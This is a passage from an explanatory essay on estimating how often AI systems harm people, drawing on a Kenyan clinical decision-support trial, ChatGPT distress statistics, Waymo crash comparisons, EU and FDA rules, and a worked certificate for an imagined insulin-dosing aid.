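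The 2026 trial included two expert reviews. In one, physicians read 1,000 of the outputs behind AI Consult's red alerts, its most serious warnings. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In the other, reviewers examined the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the study and found no causal link to AI Consult.

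In the main analysis, 17 of these events happened in the control arm, where clinicians were supposed to be working without the aid, so the finding mostly concerns the 14 events in the AI arm. If the reviewers would have recognized any event that the aid caused, finding none among 4,693 patients supports a ceiling of about 0.1% for hospitalization and death caused by the aid, allowing for clustering. Without that assumption, the ceiling is the earlier figure of about 0.5%, because the aid might have caused all 14 events. A developer who quotes the lower figure should say that it depends on the reviewers' judgment.

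Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance was safe in the trial, but they warn against reading the lack of a difference between the arms as evidence of safety equivalence. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports "no evidence of harm". That wording is defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the aid harmed nobody.

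Reviewers learn more if they can see what a clinician had planned before reading the AI's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians pressed a button to consult the AI. The records included the clinicians' notes from before and after they saw its advice. Physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those, at least part of it appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the advice fully or partly removed a risk that was present in the first notes.

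The first notes are some evidence of what would have happened without the aid, but clinicians sometimes change their minds without it, and in 13 visits they introduced a new risk that the reviewers did not attribute to the AI. In many of the most serious cases, the AI also endorsed or overlooked a mistake the clinician had already made. Follow-up found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice, but the study had no control group.

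The results of a review depend on who does it. In an earlier audit, Penda's own quality team rated 99 of the aid's outputs and found none harmful. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none among 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. Penda's team may have applied a different standard or seen different kinds of output. Even within the later review, one physician contributed 10 of the 37 cases the panel classed as major safety concerns.

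Case review works best when reviewers can trace a harm to its cause, as with the copied overdoses in the earlier example. The review of 1,000 red-alert outputs was not designed to find visits in which the aid showed green and a clinician stopped looking for a problem. Reviewers also cannot detect a small increase in a common problem. If an aid raises the rate of return visits from 2% to 3%, each return visit looks ordinary, and detecting the increase requires a control group.

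The trial's control group allows a lower bound on how often the AI aid changed a diabetes classification. Clinicians judged 50% of the patients they assessed to be at risk of type 2 diabetes in the AI arm, compared with 54% in the control arm. At face value, at least 4% of patients were not classified as at risk but would have been without the aid. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the aid had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, in which case they lost nothing by missing the at-risk classification. The lower bound is evidence that classifications changed, but a claim of harm also needs evidence that the change was bad for the patient.

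Harm can also fall on people other than the patient whose record the reviewers read. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, and those without it spent 13.0. If other patients waited longer as a result, a reviewer would have had no reason to link any harm from the delay to AI Consult.

### Counts without a denominator

Penda's staff filed seven safety reports in the AI group and five in the other group, or 3.4 and 2.6 reports per 10,000 visits. Chance could easily produce this difference. Most counts of AI incidents cannot be converted to rates and compared with a group that didn't use AI, because nobody knows how often people used the systems or how often the same problems occur without AI.

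Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes the lack of data on how much AI is used. If reported incidents double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them more, detecting more of the failures, or reporting more of them. Driverless cars largely avoid this problem because companies and regulators can count miles. In hiring, by contrast, nearly every large American company uses software to screen applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences.

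Santoro lists several possible denominators in health care: every output of the AI system, every clinical decision it informs and every patient encounter in which it is active. AI Consult gave 155,450 responses in the AI group, more than seven per visit, so the seven safety reports amount to about one per 22,000 responses or one per 2,900 visits. An individual harm rate needs people as its denominator, because otherwise a developer could lower the rate by having the product produce more outputs.

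Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. This breakdown could raise the lower bound on harm, as splitting workers by experience did in the earlier example. But Santoro acknowledges that even a well-measured rate does not show whether AI caused the outcomes. Showing that requires a comparison with care delivered without AI.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

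OpenAI has published rates of distress among ChatGPT users, but without a comparison group. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 shares still applied to a billion users, they would represent about 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week.

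These figures measure prevalence. They could be the same whether ChatGPT caused all of these crises or none of them, and it might also have prevented others. Many of these people may have been in crisis before they opened the app. To learn the average effect, we would need to know how many of the same users would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

The harm that ChatGPT causes could also exceed these figures. Some users in crisis never mention it to a chatbot, and different people may be in crisis in different weeks, so the share over a year could be much higher than the weekly share. The detection system may also flag users by mistake, and when true cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds both but wrongly flags another five. The reported share would be 0.07%, and five of every seven people counted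 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI's claims about better answers belong in the same category as the paired comparisons of outputs. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported an independent test of 77 AI model versions in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. Both tests support claims about what the models write, but they don't measure what happens to users.

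McBain and colleagues, who studied how common mental health discussions are in public chatbot conversations, call for standardized reporting, according to the medical reference service epocrates (2026). Standardized reporting would make it easier to compare companies and follow trends, but a company would still need an experiment to measure its effect on users. For example, when OpenAI next changes how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, it could first give the change to a random group of users and compare their later outcomes with those of other users. This would show the average effect of the new version compared with the old one, but not the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

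### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates along with the miles driven and a comparison with human drivers. Its latest figures cover about 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

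These are net effects. A reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%, implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Human drivers would therefore have avoided at most three of the serious crashes that Waymo's cars had, and Waymo's cars must have avoided between 55 and 58 that human drivers would have had.

The high end of that range is probably closer to the truth, because human drivers on the same trips would have crashed at other times and places. The people hurt in the three crashes are therefore mostly not the people human drivers would have hurt. An exception would be a crash in which another car ran a red light and would have hit whoever was there. A regulator could reasonably accept three crashes in place of 58, but the claim that "Waymo's cars made nobody worse off" would almost certainly be false.

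Nobody randomly assigned these trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so the claim depends on a fair benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles, describes how the researchers calculated one from police-reported crashes and the miles people drove. They matched it to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. The result would be different for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home.

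Results for a single city can rest on very few crashes. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. By the earlier 3/n rule, a record of zero is compatible with a rate up to 2.5 times the human one. More common events provide stronger evidence for Atlanta. Waymo had 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 86% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and both differences are statistically significant.

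### What regulators require before approval

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must reduce these risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. The EU has postponed Article 9, along with other requirements, until at least December 2027.

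Article 9 does not require an individual harm rate. It specifies no baseline, so a provider does not have to work out how many people would have been better off without the system. A harm ceiling would still fit the rule well. Before testing, a provider could set a threshold of 1% for a serious outcome, then check whether the share of users with that outcome, including users it could not reach, stays below the threshold.

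EU law requires a medical device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients, and US law requires its probable benefits to health to outweigh its probable risks. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewers consider how severe the harmful events are and what proportion of patients are likely to experience one. Manufacturers can use rates of adverse events and average effects as evidence. They do not have to show whether the patients who did badly would have done well without the device.

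For most devices that the FDA clears, the manufacturer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device is then the baseline. As with two software versions that have the same accuracy, equal average performance would not show how many patients do worse with the new device.

Trials generally cannot supply an individual harm rate, so regulators could not reasonably require one for approval. They could instead require an upper limit for each serious outcome. The FDA already comes close to this by asking what proportion of patients experience a harmful event.

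Some AI products never reach such a review. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial relied on ethics committees, county and national research authorities, and an independent safety board. Santoro calls several US rules on AI in health care disclosure regimes, which require companies to describe their training data and how they manage bias. In their review of the 2024 version, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers will take on continuous monitoring unless a regulator requires it.

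### A certificate for an imagined product

Suppose a company sells InsulinGuide 2.3, an imagined AI aid that suggests insulin doses to nurses in diabetes clinics. The company randomly assigns 6,000 patients to dosing with the aid and 6,000 to usual dosing. Within 30 days, 60 patients in the aid group and 72 in the usual-dosing group die or need emergency hospital care. The researchers lose touch with 30 patients in each group. The company could defend the following certificate.

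| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | InsulinGuide 2.3, with the model, prompt and display used in the trial |
| Users | Nurses who have completed the trial's training and who approve every dose |
| Outcome | Death or emergency hospital admission from any cause |
| Time window | 30 days after the first suggested dose |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes who are starting insulin at clinics like those in the trial |
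| Baseline | Nurses choosing doses from the clinic's usual chart |
| Average effect | Between 0.6 percentage points lower and 0.2 points higher than the baseline |
| Range for the harm rate | 0% to 1.8%, or up to 1,800 people per 100,000 |
| Confidence level | 95% for the average effect and, separately, for the upper limit on harm |
| Assumptions | Patients' outcomes do not affect one another, and future patients resemble those in the trial. For the average effect only, missing patients resemble the others |
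| Not established | That the aid harms no one, or that it is safe for other outcomes or over longer periods |
| Void if | The company changes the model, prompt, dose limits or display, or clinics use the aid for other patients or without a nurse's approval |

The upper limit counts the 60 known adverse outcomes and all 30 missing patients in the aid group, which makes 90 out of 6,000, or 1.5%. Allowing for sampling error raises it to 1.8%. If the company had left out the missing patients, the limit would have been about 1.2%. Because the outcome includes admissions from any cause, nobody has to decide which ones the aid caused. This limit holds for any baseline, but the certificate still has to include one because the average effect depends on it.

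AI Consult's history shows why a certificate should specify both the software and how people use it. The 2025 study tested the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and the later trial tested the May 2025 release. In the 2025 study, the estimated reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which could have been chance. It was 16% after Penda had improved the software and started coaching clinicians and tracking their responses to red alerts. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might not get the same result.

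An update would void the certificate, but the company might not need a full new trial immediately. It could run the trial's patient records through version 2.4 and compare the suggested doses. If the two versions suggest the same dose for 99.5% of patients, and the aid affects patients only through the suggested dose, the update can raise the share with an adverse outcome by at most 0.5 percentage points. The company could then certify a limit of 2.3% while it collects new outcomes. Its claim would weaken if it kept postponing a new trial. After ten such updates, the limit would be 6.8%.

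### Whether such ranges are useful

A regulator might find this certificate frustrating because a range from zero to 1.8% does not settle whether to approve the aid. Ranges for common outcomes are far wider, such as zero to 43% for wrong choices in the chatbot study. A company could also quote the zero, point out that nobody can prove a higher figure, and keep selling a product that injures people.

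Regulators can prevent this by treating the upper limit as the harm rate until the developer reduces it, so that poor follow-up counts against the product. InsulinGuide's developer would then have a reason to trace the 30 missing patients, because finding that they were all well would reduce the upper limit from 1.8% to about 1.2%. Where the lower limit is above zero, the developer cannot argue that harm may not have occurred.

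The complaint that the bounds are wide is harder to answer when the outcome is common. AI Consult would fail any ceiling on diagnostic errors below 29%, even though it reduced them on average. A regulator who applied such a ceiling would reject many products that help more people than they harm. Regulators would do better to keep ceilings for rare and serious outcomes. For common outcomes, they could rely on average effects and check for groups whose risk rises. Demanding a single harm rate would not better inform the decision. For AI Consult's diagnostic errors, that rate is zero under monotonicity and 19% under independence, so the decision would depend on which assumption was chosen.
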